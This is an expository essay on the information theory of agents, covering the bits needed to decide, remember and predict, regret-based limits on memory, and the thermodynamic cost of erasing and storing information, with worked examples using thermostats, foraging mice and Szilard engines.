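Raising the reward from 0.5 to 0.6 takes only 0.03 bits, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 takes 0.47. An agent that has to economise on information may therefore do best to make some mistakes. To find the best compromise, van Dijk and Polani choose the policy that minimises

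$$I(S;A) - \beta \times (\text{expected reward})$$

where $\beta$ is the number of bits that a point is worth. In this example, the odds of the right action should be $2^\beta$ to 1. If a point is worth 2 bits, the agent should be right four times out of five.

The agent would need less information if one state were more common. If the room is cold three times out of four, always turning the heater on earns 0.75 points per decision with no information, and a perfect score requires 0.811 bits. A better sensor wouldn't change these figures. An agent with two actions could never use more than 1 bit per decision, even if its sensor could distinguish a thousand temperatures.

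The number of bits in an agent's actions doesn't show why it makes mistakes. An agent that is wrong one time in ten may have a poor sensor or a faulty switch, or it may be accepting errors to save bits. If the errors are equally common in both states, its actions carry 0.53 bits about the state in all three cases.

### The cost of departing from a default

We can also measure the information in a decision by comparing it with a default policy, which gives the probability of each action before the agent looks at the state. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, define the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

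$$\log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi(a)}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\hat\pi$ the default. The average of this cost over the actions taken in a state is the relative entropy between the policy and the default. A perfect thermostat in the equally cold and warm room pays 1 bit for each decision if its default is to turn the heater on half the time, because it replaces a probability of 1/2 with certainty.

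Tishby and Polani's default is the agent's own policy averaged over all states. If the states are equally likely, the average number of bits needed to act is then exactly the mutual information between state and action. Any other default adds bits that have nothing to do with the state. Suppose the default is to turn the heater on nine times out of ten. The perfect thermostat then needs 0.15 bits to turn it on and 3.32 to turn it off, an average of 1.74 bits, although its actions still carry only 1 bit about the room. A heater that is always on needs 0.15 bits per decision, although it uses no information. We therefore need to know the default before we can treat the number of bits as evidence of information about the world.

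The bits an agent needs also add up over time, and its choices affect which decisions it will face later. van Dijk and Polani suggest that an animal might follow a well-trodden path instead of pushing through dense forest because the path requires less attention. Suppose the path takes twelve minutes and has no turnings, while the forest route takes eight minutes and has five forks where the animal must look to choose left or right. If each fork takes 1 bit, the path takes four more minutes but needs 5 fewer bits. An agent that minimised only the bits needed for its current decision could miss this reduction.

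Tishby and Polani therefore add up the costs over the whole future. They also include the environment's part in what happens. Each step contributes

$$\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)}{\hat p(s')} + \log_2 \frac{\pi(a' \mid s')}{\hat\pi(a')}$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, $p$ gives the environment's true probabilities, and $\hat p$ is a default that treats all states as equally likely. When the thermostat turns the heater on in a cold room, the room becomes warm with probability 0.8 instead of the default 0.5, so the first term averages 0.28 bits. If the thermostat never makes mistakes, its next decision contributes 1 bit, for a total of 1.28.

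Only the second term concerns the agent's decisions. The first measures how strongly the room responds to the heater, and it would be the same even if the thermostat's internal model predicted that heaters cool rooms.

Tishby and Polani add that if handling information takes resources, evolution should favour sensors that pick up only the part of the predictable future that affects an organism's rewards. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, but it gives a reason to expect an animal's internal model to leave out a lot.

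### Ortega on probability and cost

Ortega uses an action's code length to measure the resources it requires, so less probable actions require more. The idea is that an agent's construction makes some actions easier than others, which is why a biologist can infer an animal's habits from its anatomy.

Ortega then uses the same quantity to measure preference. Suppose the gain in utility from an event depends only on the event's probability, more probable events bring larger gains, and the gain from two events together is the gain from the first plus the gain from the second given the first. The only formula that satisfies all three conditions is

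$$\text{utility gain} = \alpha \log_2 P$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that converts bits into utility. The gains are never positive, so the best an agent can do is choose actions that lose little. An agent that takes one action twice as often as another therefore values it more by $\alpha$. The formula applies only where the system itself sets the probabilities. People lose the lottery far more often than they win it, but not because they prefer to lose.

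If an agent starts with a policy $P_0$ and pays $\alpha$ for every bit of relative entropy when it changes, the best new policy is

$$P(a) \propto P_0(a)\, 2^{U(a)/\alpha}$$

where $U(a)$ is the reward for action $a$. Suppose the room is cold, so "on" earns 1 point and "off" earns nothing. The agent starts by choosing each half the time, and a bit costs half a point. The best policy is to choose "on" with probability 0.8. It earns 0.8 points and costs 0.28 bits, or 0.14 points, which leaves 0.66. Always choosing "on" would earn 1 point but cost half a point, leaving 0.5, no better than making no change. As bits become cheaper, the best policy approaches certainty, and as they become more expensive, it approaches the starting policy.

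The formula also shows why an observer can't read preferences directly from a policy. An agent that chooses "on" four times out of five may have started with even odds and changed because it prefers warmth, or it may have started with that habit and not care about the temperature.

The bits in this formula can also represent the effort of working out what to do. In Ortega's example, a program looks for the largest number in a randomly ordered list of the numbers 1 to 10, but may stop before checking them all. The number it picks averages 5.5 if it checks one number, 7.3 if it checks two, 9.2 if it checks five, and 10 if it checks all ten. The relative entropy between the program's choices and a random pick grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of comparisons, from 0.36 bits after one comparison to 3.32 bits after nine.

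This proportion holds only for a list of fixed length. Finding the largest of ten numbers takes 9 comparisons and yields about 3.3 bits. Finding the largest of a thousand takes 999 comparisons, over a hundred times as many, but yields only about 10 bits, three times as many. An agent that uses few bits may still have done a lot of calculation to find them.

### One decision and a whole policy

The bits in a decision concern the current state. A policy can also contain information about the environment's *laws*, meaning the probabilities of what follows each action. For an environment with $n$ states and an agent with $m$ actions, Harwood and colleagues derived a figure of $n \log_2 m$ bits, which measures information about these laws.

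Their proof compares any two policies. If the first policy is best in some environment, swapping the effects of the two policies' actions wherever they differ creates an environment where the second is best, because it now produces exactly what the first one used to. This pairs every environment that favours the first policy with one that favours the second, so each policy is best in an equal share of all possible environments. Exact ties need such a precise balance of probabilities that they take up no share. There are $m^n$ policies, so learning which is best narrows the possible environments by a factor of $m^n$, which is $n \log_2 m$ bits.

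The argument works whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones or averages them over an unlimited time. The outsider doesn't have to consider all environments equally likely either, as long as their expectations wouldn't change if someone relabelled the actions.

How much an outsider can learn from an agent's choices depends on how demanding the agent's goals are. If every state earns the same reward, every policy is equally good and the outsider learns nothing. In a room with two states and two actions, one ordinary reward gives 2 bits. Fully describing the room's laws takes four probabilities, each between 0 and 1. Narrowing one of them to a range of 0.02 takes about 5.6 bits, so narrowing all four takes about 23. The agent's choices can provide that much only if it is also competent at more detailed goals, such as the either-or goals that reveal transition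 probabilities. The number of bits has no upper limit, because an exact probability can have infinitely many digits.

The number of bits in a policy can be very different from the number its decisions use. Suppose an environment has a thousand states and the best policy is to turn the heater on in all of them. Each decision uses no information about the current state, but the outsider learns 1,000 bits about the environment's laws from the policy. The perfect thermostat's policy contains only 2 bits about the room's laws, but the thermostat can use over half a million bits about the room's changing state in a year if it makes a decision every minute.

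The 1,000 bits measure how much the outsider learns, having started with no idea which of the $2^{1000}$ possible policies was best. Someone who already expected heating to be the right choice everywhere would learn much less. The agent itself doesn't need 1,000 bits of space to hold the policy, since a short program can turn a heater on every time. Harwood and colleagues would like to prove a similar result with a measure based on program length, which would be closer to what an agent has to contain.

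### Information without prediction

A controller can use information about the present without predicting the effects of its actions. The sighted controller that flips a switch only when it is down could be a single wire from a sensor to a motor. Its action carries 1 bit about the switch's current position. Whoever connected the wire had to know what a flip does, but the wire doesn't represent that fact.

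The observer, however, must know what the actions do to calculate $\Delta_{\text{blind}}$. The theorem gives a lower limit on the controller's information about the state, but no limit on its information about the consequences of its actions.

A controller that acts repeatedly can use what it observed earlier in place of a new observation, sometimes without predicting anything. Touchette and Lloyd allow for earlier observations by measuring the system's uncertainty given everything the controller has already done, and counting only the information that is new at each step. Suppose a lamp turns itself on and off in alternate minutes, and a controller has to close a shutter whenever the lamp is on. The controller needs to look at the lamp only once. It could then keep time by predicting the lamp's next change, but a wheel that turned once every two minutes and closed the shutter for half of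 each turn would work just as well.

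## The bits needed to record and to remember

An agent that is just a wire from a sensor to a motor stores nothing, but many agents need to remember some of their past. A record preserves the agent's whole history of observations and actions. A memory that keeps only what the agent still needs can be much smaller. For example, a ship's log is a record, but to choose a course the navigator may need only the ship's present position, which is two numbers she can work out from the log.

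### The cost of a record

Suppose an agent records its observations in a code based on its own predictor. If the predictor gives observation $o$ a probability of $q(o)$, recording it takes $\log_2(1/q(o))$ bits. Ortega and Tishby (2016), in *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices*, use this code length to measure the storage a sequence needs. They mention arithmetic coding, which comes very close to this length.

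If the environment's true probabilities are $\mu(o)$, the average length per observation is

$$\sum_o \mu(o)\log_2\frac{1}{q(o)} = \underbrace{\sum_o \mu(o)\log_2\frac{1}{\mu(o)}}_{\text{entropy of the source}} + \underbrace{\sum_o \mu(o)\log_2\frac{\mu(o)}{q(o)}}_{\text{relative entropy}}$$

This follows from writing $1/q$ as $1/\mu$ times $\mu/q$ and separating the logarithms. The entropy depends only on the source, so a better predictor can't reduce it. The relative entropy is positive unless $q = \mu$, when it is zero. When the probabilities change with the history, the same formula applies at each step, and the record's expected length is the sum over the steps.

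The table gives the results for the source that emits a 1 nine times in ten.

| Predictor's probability of a 1 | Entropy per observation | Relative entropy per observation | Bits for 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.469 | 0 | 469 |
| 0.5 (indifferent) | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 (reversed) | 0.469 | 2.536 | 3,005 |
| 0.999 (overconfident) | 0.469 | 0.529 | 998 |

High, the agent with the correct predictor, needs 469 bits to record the 1,000 digits. Low, whose predictor is reversed, needs over six times as many, and would use two thirds less storage if it listed the digits directly. Recording the agents' actions would add no bits, because each agent is certain to press left and an event with a probability of 1 takes 0 bits to record.

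An agent can keep a short record without knowing in advance how common 1s are. If it predicts with the rule of succession, which adds one imaginary 1 and one imaginary 0 to its counts, its record of 1,000 observations takes about 474 bits on average, only 5 more than High's.

### When the cost is visible

High and Low have the same policy, so someone who sees only their button presses can't tell that one keeps a much longer record. An engineer who can measure each agent's storage use can easily tell them apart.

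The number of bits an agent uses per observation can also affect its actions if its storage runs out. A 3,000-bit tape has room for about 6,400 of High's observations but only about 1,000 of Low's. If each agent presses right when its tape is full, Low will do so much sooner. The agents then no longer have the same policy, because after some histories one presses left and the other presses right. If a full tape instead overwrites its oldest entries, the policies stay the same and the agents' actions don't reveal the difference in bits.

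Measuring the storage may not reveal the predictor either. If both agents store plain digits, each needs 1,000 bits, whatever it expects. Even if an agent's predictor sets the length of its record, different predictors can lead to almost the same length. As the table shows, a record of about 1,000 bits could come from an indifferent agent or from one that is nearly certain of a 1. A source that produced equal numbers of 1s and 0s would distinguish the two agents, because the indifferent one would still need 1,000 bits while the overconfident one would need almost 5,000.

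An engineer who can read the tape can identify the agent's predictor more reliably, because decoding a record requires the predictor that encoded it. If they also saw the original observations, they can try different predictors until one decodes the tape into those observations.

### From a record to a memory

The agent that uses the rule of succession needs only its counts to make predictions, not its 474-bit record. After 1,000 observations, the number of 1s can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so about 10 bits are enough to store it.

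royf (2012), in *The Bayesian Agent*, describes such agents by splitting them into two rules. (royf is the researcher Roy Fox.) The inference policy says how the agent's memory changes when an observation arrives, and the action policy says what the agent does in each memory state:

$$\text{inference policy: } q(M_t \mid M_{t-1}, O_t) \qquad\qquad \text{action policy: } \pi(A_t \mid M_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory at step $t$, $O_t$ is the observation and $A_t$ is the action. This $q$ gives probabilities for the agent's next memory state, not for its next observation. Together, the two rules produce the agent's policy in the ordinary sense, but the policy doesn't determine the rules. For example, the four-position dial and the two-position switch that tracked odd and even counts produced the same outputs with different inference policies.

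*Reinforcement, Preference and Utility*, an earlier post in the same series, assumes that a designer's preferences concern the world and the agent's actions, never the agent's memory. For instance, an agent that predicts the stock market accurately is useless if it neither invests well nor reports its predictions to someone who does. By this standard, High and Low are equally good designs.

royf compares two extreme inference policies. One ignores every observation, as a rock more or less does. The other loses nothing that bears on the present state of the world. Keeping the full history would achieve this, but the history grows without limit, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially, so it soon becomes hard even to specify what to do after each one.

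The agent can instead keep a statistic, which is anything calculated from the history. A statistic is *sufficient* for the state of the world if, once it is known, the history adds no information about that state. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if the agent can't discard any more of it without losing information about the state. royf explains that the belief state, the probability of each possible state given the history, is both.

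The agent must also be able to update its memory using only the old memory and the new observation. If $\sigma$ gives the probability of each observation in each state and $p$ the probability of moving from one state to another, the new belief in state $w'$ is

$$B_{t+1}(w') \;\propto\; \sigma(O_{t+1} \mid w') \sum_{w} p(w' \mid w, A_t)\, B_t(w)$$

Suppose a room is equally likely to start cold or warm, and has a 0.1 probability of switching before each new reading. The agent's sensor is right four times out of five. After one "cold" reading, the agent believes the room is cold with probability 0.8. By the next reading, this falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Another "cold" reading multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability to 0.92. If the room never changed, the probability would be 0.94, so the update automatically gives the older reading less weight.

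An agent that only has to say whether the room is more likely to be cold or warm can need to remember more than its latest verdict. In a room that never changes, for example, the verdict is "cold" after either one or two cold readings. If the next reading is warm, the agent should be undecided if it had seen one cold reading, but still favour "cold" if it had seen two.

Bayesian updating also requires $\sigma$ and $p$, which describe how the world works. royf points out that the designer can build them into the update rule without giving the agent explicit access to them. For example, engineers designing a Mars rover know the planet's gravity and can build it into the software, but the rover has to measure the wind and remember the result. A correct belief state is therefore evidence that the agent or its designer knew the laws of the environment.

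One reader of royf's posts objected that a belief state with a probability for every possible state of the world would be hugely wasteful, and another, Stuart Armstrong, pointed out that the argument doesn't establish when a history will compress to a sensible size. Suppose an agent monitors 20 rooms, each of which is cold or warm. There are over a million combinations, so a full table of probabilities has over a million entries, while a record of 100 cold-or-warm readings takes 100 bits. The belief state still contains the least information, which is what royf means by minimal, but it can take up more space than the record when written out in full. The 100 readings can lead to at most $2^{100}$ different beliefs, so a label for one of them needs no more than 100 bits. But an agent that stored only the label would have to recalculate the probabilities whenever it needed them.

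### What an agent can forget

Information in memory can become useless even if the memory itself doesn't change. In the room that sometimes switches, one reading gives the agent 0.278 bits about the room's temperature at the time. By the next step, the same reading gives only 0.173 bits about the current temperature, and the other 0.105 bits are only about the earlier one.

royf (2013), in *Update Then Forget*, gives a formula for the amount of information that becomes useless when the world changes from $W_t$ to $W_{t+1}$:

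$$I(W_t, A_t; M_t) - I(W_{t+1}; M_t)$$

The first term is the information in the agent's memory about the old state and the action it takes, and the second is the information in the same memory about the new state.

royf's example is a hand of poker. By the end of the hand a player may have learned about 50 bits about the deck, from the betting and from the cards the others reveal. Perhaps 2 or 3 of those bits also say something about an opponent, such as how often they bluff. When the player shuffles, the order of the cards no longer has anything to do with the last hand. The 2 or 3 bits about the opponent remain useful, but the player can safely forget the other 40-odd.

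The formula includes the action because an agent can also know about the future by causing it. Suppose the player secretly arranges the deck instead of shuffling it, replacing 50 known bits with 100 new ones. If we compared only what the player knew about the deck before and after, we would get 50 − 100 = −50, as if there were nothing to forget. With the action included, the player's memory starts with 150 bits, 50 about the old order and 100 about the arrangement the player is about to make. Subtracting the 100 bits about the new order leaves 50 that the player can forget.

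The result can never be negative. The memory is connected to the new state only through the old state and the action, so it can't contain more information about the new state than about those two together.

royf concludes that an ideal agent should update on new evidence and then forget it. A reader asked how such an agent could correct a mistake in its reasoning after discarding the data behind it. royf replied that the advice applies only to a perfect agent, and that people should keep their data because they update poorly. The same applies to any agent whose predictor might be wrong. Low could use a record of its observations to discover that 1s are common, but if it had kept only beliefs based on its reversed predictor, the evidence of its mistake might be gone.

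### Predictive information and statistical complexity

How much memory an agent needs for the best possible predictions depends on how its environment's past and future are related. Predictive information is the mutual information between the two. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Synchronizing to the Environment*, call the same quantity excess entropy:

$$E = I(\text{past};\text{future})$$

Statistical complexity measures what an agent has to store. It is the entropy of the environment's causal states, which group together histories that lead to the same predictions:

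$$C = \sum_s P(s)\log_2\frac{1}{P(s)}$$

Suppose each day in a town is either wet or dry, and the next day is the same three times out of four. Only today's weather helps to predict tomorrow's, so there are two causal states, "wet today" and "dry today". They are equally common, so the statistical complexity is 1 bit. Someone who doesn't know today's weather is uncertain about tomorrow's by 1 bit, and someone who does is uncertain by 0.811 bits. The predictive information is the difference, 0.189 bits, and a forecaster has to store 1 bit to get it.

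This happens because the futures that follow different causal states overlap. The past affects predictions only through the causal state, so

$$E = I(S;\text{future}) = H(S) - H(S \mid \text{future}) = C - H(S \mid \text{future})$$

The statistical complexity is therefore larger than the predictive information whenever the future doesn't fully determine which causal state came before it. If wet and dry days strictly alternated, tomorrow's weather would reveal today's, and both quantities would be 1 bit. If each day had a 51% chance of having the same weather as the day before, the statistical complexity would still be 1 bit, but the predictive information would be only about 0.0003 bits. At 50%, the two states would make the same predictions and so merge, and the statistical complexity would drop to zero.

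The same gap appears for the agent that counts 1s. It should make slightly different predictions after 900 ones in 1,000 than after 901, so it needs about 10 bits to keep all the counts separate. But those predictions are so similar that future observations would rarely show which count was right. If all biases were equally likely to begin with, the count would provide only about 4.4 bits of information about all future observations.

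Crutchfield and Feldman also describe predictive information as the "cost of amnesia". If the forecaster forgets today's weather, tomorrow's will surprise her by an extra 0.189 bits on average, but her later forecasts will be unaffected. If she never remembers the previous day, she has this extra surprise every day. Her record of 1,000 days then takes 1,000 bits, which one bit of working memory would reduce to about 811.

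An agent that ignores patterns in its environment will also overestimate how random the environment is. The weather over ten days has an entropy of 8.30 bits. Dividing by ten gives 0.83 bits a day, more than the true long-run rate of 0.811, because the calculation treats the days as unrelated. Crutchfield and Feldman prove that once an observer has seen enough to know the environment's state, the excess is $E/L$ for a block of $L$ observations. Someone who assumed that the past gave a full bit about the future would make the opposite mistake. They would calculate (8.30 − 1)/10 = 0.73 bits a day and think the weather more predictable than it is.

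Ortega and Tishby simulated agents playing a two-armed slot machine and found that predictive information grew at very different rates, depending on what the agent had to learn.

- An agent that already knew how often each arm paid out needed no memory, and its past carried no information about its future.
- For an agent that knew each arm paid out either a quarter or three quarters of the time, there were four possibilities. The predictive information levelled off at about 2 bits, just enough to identify one of the four.
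- For an agent that allowed any payout rate for each arm, it kept growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays.
- For an agent that had to learn about an unlimited series of such machines, it grew roughly as the number of plays to the power 0.63.

These figures are for agents that chose their arms at random. In every case the predictive information grew more slowly than the record. Ortega and Tishby explain that this is true of any process whose statistics don't change over time, because most of a long record is noise that doesn't help with prediction.

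Both measures describe an environment, or an agent and environment together, so we can't tell from them alone what is in any particular agent. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, connect them to agents by assuming that a "cognitive agent" builds the smallest predictor that is as accurate as possible. Under that assumption, the statistical complexity is how much the agent remembers. But an agent need not build such a predictor, since a person can live in the same town without remembering anything about its weather.

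### What low regret forces an agent to remember

Nayebi weakens the assumption that the agent predicts as well as possible, and assumes only that it does well on average when it bets on what it will observe. The agent may be unable to observe the environment's state, so it may need its memory to choose its bets.

Each bet concerns a *test*, which is a sequence of actions and a set of outcomes that count as success, such as "turn left and find food". The agent first predicts whether the test will succeed, using a yes-or-no *report bit*, an extra output that has no effect on the environment. It then carries out the test's actions and wins if its prediction was right. The report bit is necessary because the test dictates all the agent's other actions, so they can't show which outcome the agent expects.

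Suppose a mouse passes a sign that is equally likely to point left or right, then walks down a corridor to a junction. With probability 0.8, the food is on the side the sign pointed to. The corridor looks the same in either case, so the mouse's latest observation doesn't help it predict where the food is. If the test is "turn left and find food", the mouse should answer yes if the sign pointed left, because the chance of success is then 0.8, and no if it pointed right, because the chance is then 0.2.

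If the mouse's memory is in the same state whichever way the sign pointed, the mouse must answer yes with the same probability $x$ in both cases.

1. If the sign pointed left, the mouse wins with probability $0.8x + 0.2(1-x)$.
2. If the sign pointed right, it wins with probability $0.2x + 0.8(1-x)$.
3. These add up to 1 for any $x$, so the mouse wins half the time on average.
4. A mouse that remembered the sign would win with probability 0.8. The regret of the forgetful mouse is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375, and it can't reduce this by choosing a different $x$.

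Nayebi's theorem extends this calculation to many histories and tests. Draw a pair of histories that end in the same observation, and a test. If the agent's average regret is $\bar\delta$, then

$$P(\text{memory merges the pair, and the test calls for opposite bets}) \;\leq\; \frac{2\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

Opposite bets count only if they are clear, meaning that the chance of success is at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$ after one history and at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$ after the other. For the mouse, $\gamma$ is 0.3 and $c(\gamma)$ is 0.75. An agent with an average regret of 0.03 can therefore merge histories that call for such bets at most 8% of the time. If the sign were right only 55% of the time, the limit would be 33%, because each mistake would add less regret.

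We can also use the theorem to work out how many bits an agent needs. Suppose the mouse passes three independent signs, one for each of three later junctions, and may then have to bet at any one of those junctions. There are eight combinations of signs, and any two of them call for opposite bets at some junction. To have no regret, the mouse must distinguish all eight, which takes at least 3 bits. It can forget the colour of the signs and everything else it saw on the way.

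This memory can be outside the mouse's head. Ortega and Tishby note that a cleaning robot with only a few internal states could use objects around it as external memory. If the mouse carried a crumb along the corridor on the side where the sign pointed, it could look at the crumb at the junction. Nayebi's theorem then wouldn't require any internal memory of the sign, because the mouse's latest observation would differ depending on which way the sign had pointed.

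### What the bets leave open

The theorem does not cover histories after which the same bet is best. If the chance of food on the left is 0.6 after one history and 0.9 after another, the mouse should answer yes after both, so it can merge them without betting any worse.

Nayebi proves that this limit remains even if the agent answers every possible yes-or-no test perfectly. In the proof's example, the observations after the start are all 0s with probability $r$ or all 1s with probability $1-r$, and the agent's actions don't affect them. For any $r$ above one half, the agent should answer yes exactly when a run of 0s would count as success. The right answers are the same for $r = 0.6$ and $r = 0.9$, so we can't tell from them which value the agent expects.

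Better bets can reveal the difference. Let the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeat this with $K$ evenly spaced chances. An agent that expects food with probability 0.8 should prefer the test to any lottery with a lower chance. With ten lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, it chooses the test eight times, which gives the correct estimate of 0.8. Nayebi proves that the average squared error of such estimates is at most

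$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05. But with an average regret of 0.02, the bound allows a typical error of about 0.2, no matter how many lotteries the experimenter offers. These are estimates of the *true* chance of success, and they match what the agent expects only if the agent uses its expectations to choose its bets.

Rare tests also require an agent to remember very little. Suppose only one test in a hundred concerns food on the left. An agent with an average regret of 0.03 could get all of those wrong and still do well on the rest, so it might remember nothing about the signs. Nayebi adds that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test.

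The results also allow an agent to remember more than it needs. The mouse may keep the colour of every sign, or a complete record, and still have no regret. Two agents with almost no regret on the same tests therefore need not have equivalent memories. But if both remember only what the clear bets require, Nayebi proves that their memory states match one to one, apart from their names.

Nayebi draws two further conclusions that seem stronger than the proofs support. The first is that if the tests fall into separate groups, low regret selects for "informational modularity". The second is that if the right answers depend on a changing background condition, low regret selects for a persistent variable that tracks the condition, which Nayebi compares to a basic component of emotion. For example, the signs might point the wrong way at weekends, so the mouse would have to know what day it was.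 But the proofs establish only that the agent's memory must differ wherever the right bets clearly differ. A single record of everything would satisfy this without separate modules or a part devoted to the day of the week.

### Agents too small for their world

So far the agent has had room for everything it needs to remember. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) consider agents that don't. They judge an agent by its average reward over unlimited time, subject to a limit on how much it can compute at each step. Forgetting what will never be useful again doesn't lower this average, and an agent can still do well after forgetting something it will need later if it can relearn it quickly.

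In one of their examples, an agent tosses coins of unknown bias, and someone may replace a coin at any step. If the chance of replacement is 0.1 per step, a coin tossed 20 steps ago has only a 12% chance of still being in use, so old results soon stop mattering. In another example, electricity prices follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. An agent with room for both patterns can learn them and then stop learning, but an agent with room for only one has to relearn each pattern when its season returns, even though the world follows the same rules every year.

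Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, argue that every real agent is too small in this way, because it is part of the world it is trying to predict. They propose measuring its ability to keep adapting by its *interactivity*:

$$\mathbb{I} = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

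Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, and behaviour means the agent's inputs and outputs over one run. Like predictive information, interactivity measures how much the past helps describe the future, but it applies to a single sequence and doesn't require probabilities.

If an agent that observes only its own actions always presses left, its future is simple to describe with or without its past, so its interactivity is close to zero. If it presses buttons at random, its future is complex, but its past doesn't help to describe it, so its interactivity is also close to zero. If it makes 1,000 random presses and then repeats them exactly, the repetition takes about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but very few given the first 1,000 presses. Its interactivity is therefore close to 1,000 bits, but the agent has to store the whole sequence to repeat it. Lewandowski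 and colleagues prove in general that the size of an agent's internal state limits its interactivity.

The definition uses only inputs and outputs, so High and Low have the same interactivity whenever they see the same observations. But nobody can calculate $K$ exactly in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues also define a practical version based on the agent's own predictor. It compares the errors the predictor would make if it stopped learning now with those it would make if it kept learning. High's and Low's predictors never change, so both agents score zero, although one predictor is right and the other is badly wrong.

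Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that tries to maximise this practical version does worse if it stops learning. This is almost true by definition because, as they note, interactivity is zero once the predictor stops changing. In a more informative experiment, they trained neural networks to choose actions that a predictor could anticipate if it kept learning but not if it was frozen. Networks that could compute only linear functions kept doing this, and did it better with more layers, but a standard nonlinear network soon failed. Greater flexibility therefore didn't guarantee that an agent could keep adapting.

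An agent with a different goal doesn't necessarily have to keep learning. For example, a thermostat in a room whose laws never change can follow the same rule forever without performing any worse.

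## The physical cost of memory

Every memory is a physical object, such as a switch, a magnet or a molecule, so using it may take energy. If useless memories use more energy than useful ones, evolution might favour agents that predict well, and engineers would have a reason to do the same. This argument holds for agents that only receive inputs, but it can fail for agents whose actions affect what they observe.

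### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a machine must release heat when it erases information. If a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, resetting it to 0 releases at least

$$Q_{\min} = kT\ln 2$$

where $T$ is the temperature in kelvins and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this is $1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693$, or about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Erasing a gigabyte would take at least $2.3 \times 10^{-11}$ joules, which a one-watt bulb uses in 23 trillionths of a second. It is convenient to call $kT \ln 2$ one unit of energy.

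Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains the principle using the laws of motion, which never turn two different states of the whole world into the same state. If two states of a memory become one, the difference between them must remain somewhere else, usually as heat in the surroundings.

Storing a bit by copying it onto a blank register doesn't merge any states, so a slow enough machine can do it with arbitrarily little energy. The same is true of clearing one of two copies that are known to match. Erasing the last copy does require a minimum amount of energy, but an agent with enough blank memory could delay that erasure.

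Even updating a belief can take almost no energy. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) shows this for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, provided that different old beliefs always lead to different new ones. An agent that multiplies its odds by four after a cold reading meets this condition, because it can recover the old odds by dividing by four as long as it still has the reading.

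The heat released by erasing data depends on how random the data are and whether the eraser uses any patterns in them. High's record of 1,000 observations took 469 bits and Low's took 3,005. Both describe the same observations, so both have an entropy of 469 bits, and an ideal eraser would release only 469 units of heat for either. An eraser that treated every digit as a fair coin toss would release 3,005 units for Low's record. Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2017), in *Above and Beyond the Landauer Bound*, prove more generally that a machine that processes data piece by piece loses energy whenever it destroys correlations between the pieces.

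### Why prediction saves energy for a passive agent

An agent can also gain energy by letting something predictable become random. In physicist Leo Szilard's imaginary engine, a box contains one molecule and a partition across the middle. An agent that knows which side the molecule is on can let it push the partition to the far end, which turns one unit of heat from the surroundings into work. But the agent's memory now holds a random bit, and erasing that bit uses up the unit of work that the engine gained.

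The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected that the agent could avoid this cost by running one program for "left" and another for "right". Each program would be written for one known memory state, so it could reset the memory without merging any states. Bennett replied that both programs then return to the same first instruction, which merges two states just as erasing does. The dispute continues, and *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the cost to measurement instead. On either account, the agent can't extract net work by repeatedly measuring, using the result and erasing it.

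It can make a profit if the world supplies predictable symbols. Let each box carry a symbol from the nine-in-ten source, with the molecule on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0. An agent that hasn't looked inside slides the partition until the left part fills a share of the box equal to its probability for a 1, and then removes the partition. If the agent gave the actual symbol a probability of $q$, the molecule's space has changed from one half of the box to $q$, and the work gained is

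$$1 - \log_2\frac{1}{q} \text{ units}$$

This is 1 minus the symbol's code length. A negative number means that the agent had to push.

| Agent | Work from a 1 | Work from a 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (expects a 1 with probability 0.9) | 0.85 | −2.32 | 0.53 |
| Low (expects a 1 with probability 0.1) | −2.32 | 0.85 | −2.00 |

Low does worse by about 2.5 units per symbol, the same as the number of extra bits it needs to record one.

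Memory helps when the symbols depend on each other. In one of Boyd and colleagues' examples, the symbol after a 1 is always 0, and the symbol after a 0 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a third of the symbols are 1s. An agent with no memory can gain only 0.08 units per symbol. An agent that remembers the last symbol gains nothing after a 0 but a full unit after a 1, an average of 0.33, even after subtracting the energy used to overwrite its memory. Boyd and colleagues prove that a device of this kind can avoid waste only if its memory contains all the information from the past that helps predict future inputs.

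Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, find a similar result for a system that an outside signal pushes around, such as a molecule in a cell. When the signal changes from $O_t$ to $O_{t+1}$, the system wastes

$$kT\ln 2\,\big[\,I(M_t;O_t) - I(M_t;O_{t+1})\,\big]$$

where $M_t$ is the system's state. The bracket is the information the system holds about the present signal minus the information it holds about the next one, a difference that Still and colleagues call "useless nostalgia". In the town where the weather stays the same three days out of four, a system whose state matched today's weather would hold 1 bit about today and 0.189 bits about tomorrow, so it would waste 0.811 units a day.

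A system with no memory has no nostalgia and wastes nothing in this way. The result therefore favours memories that predict over memories that don't, but it doesn't show that an agent should have a memory. Still and colleagues also assume that the system can't influence the signal.

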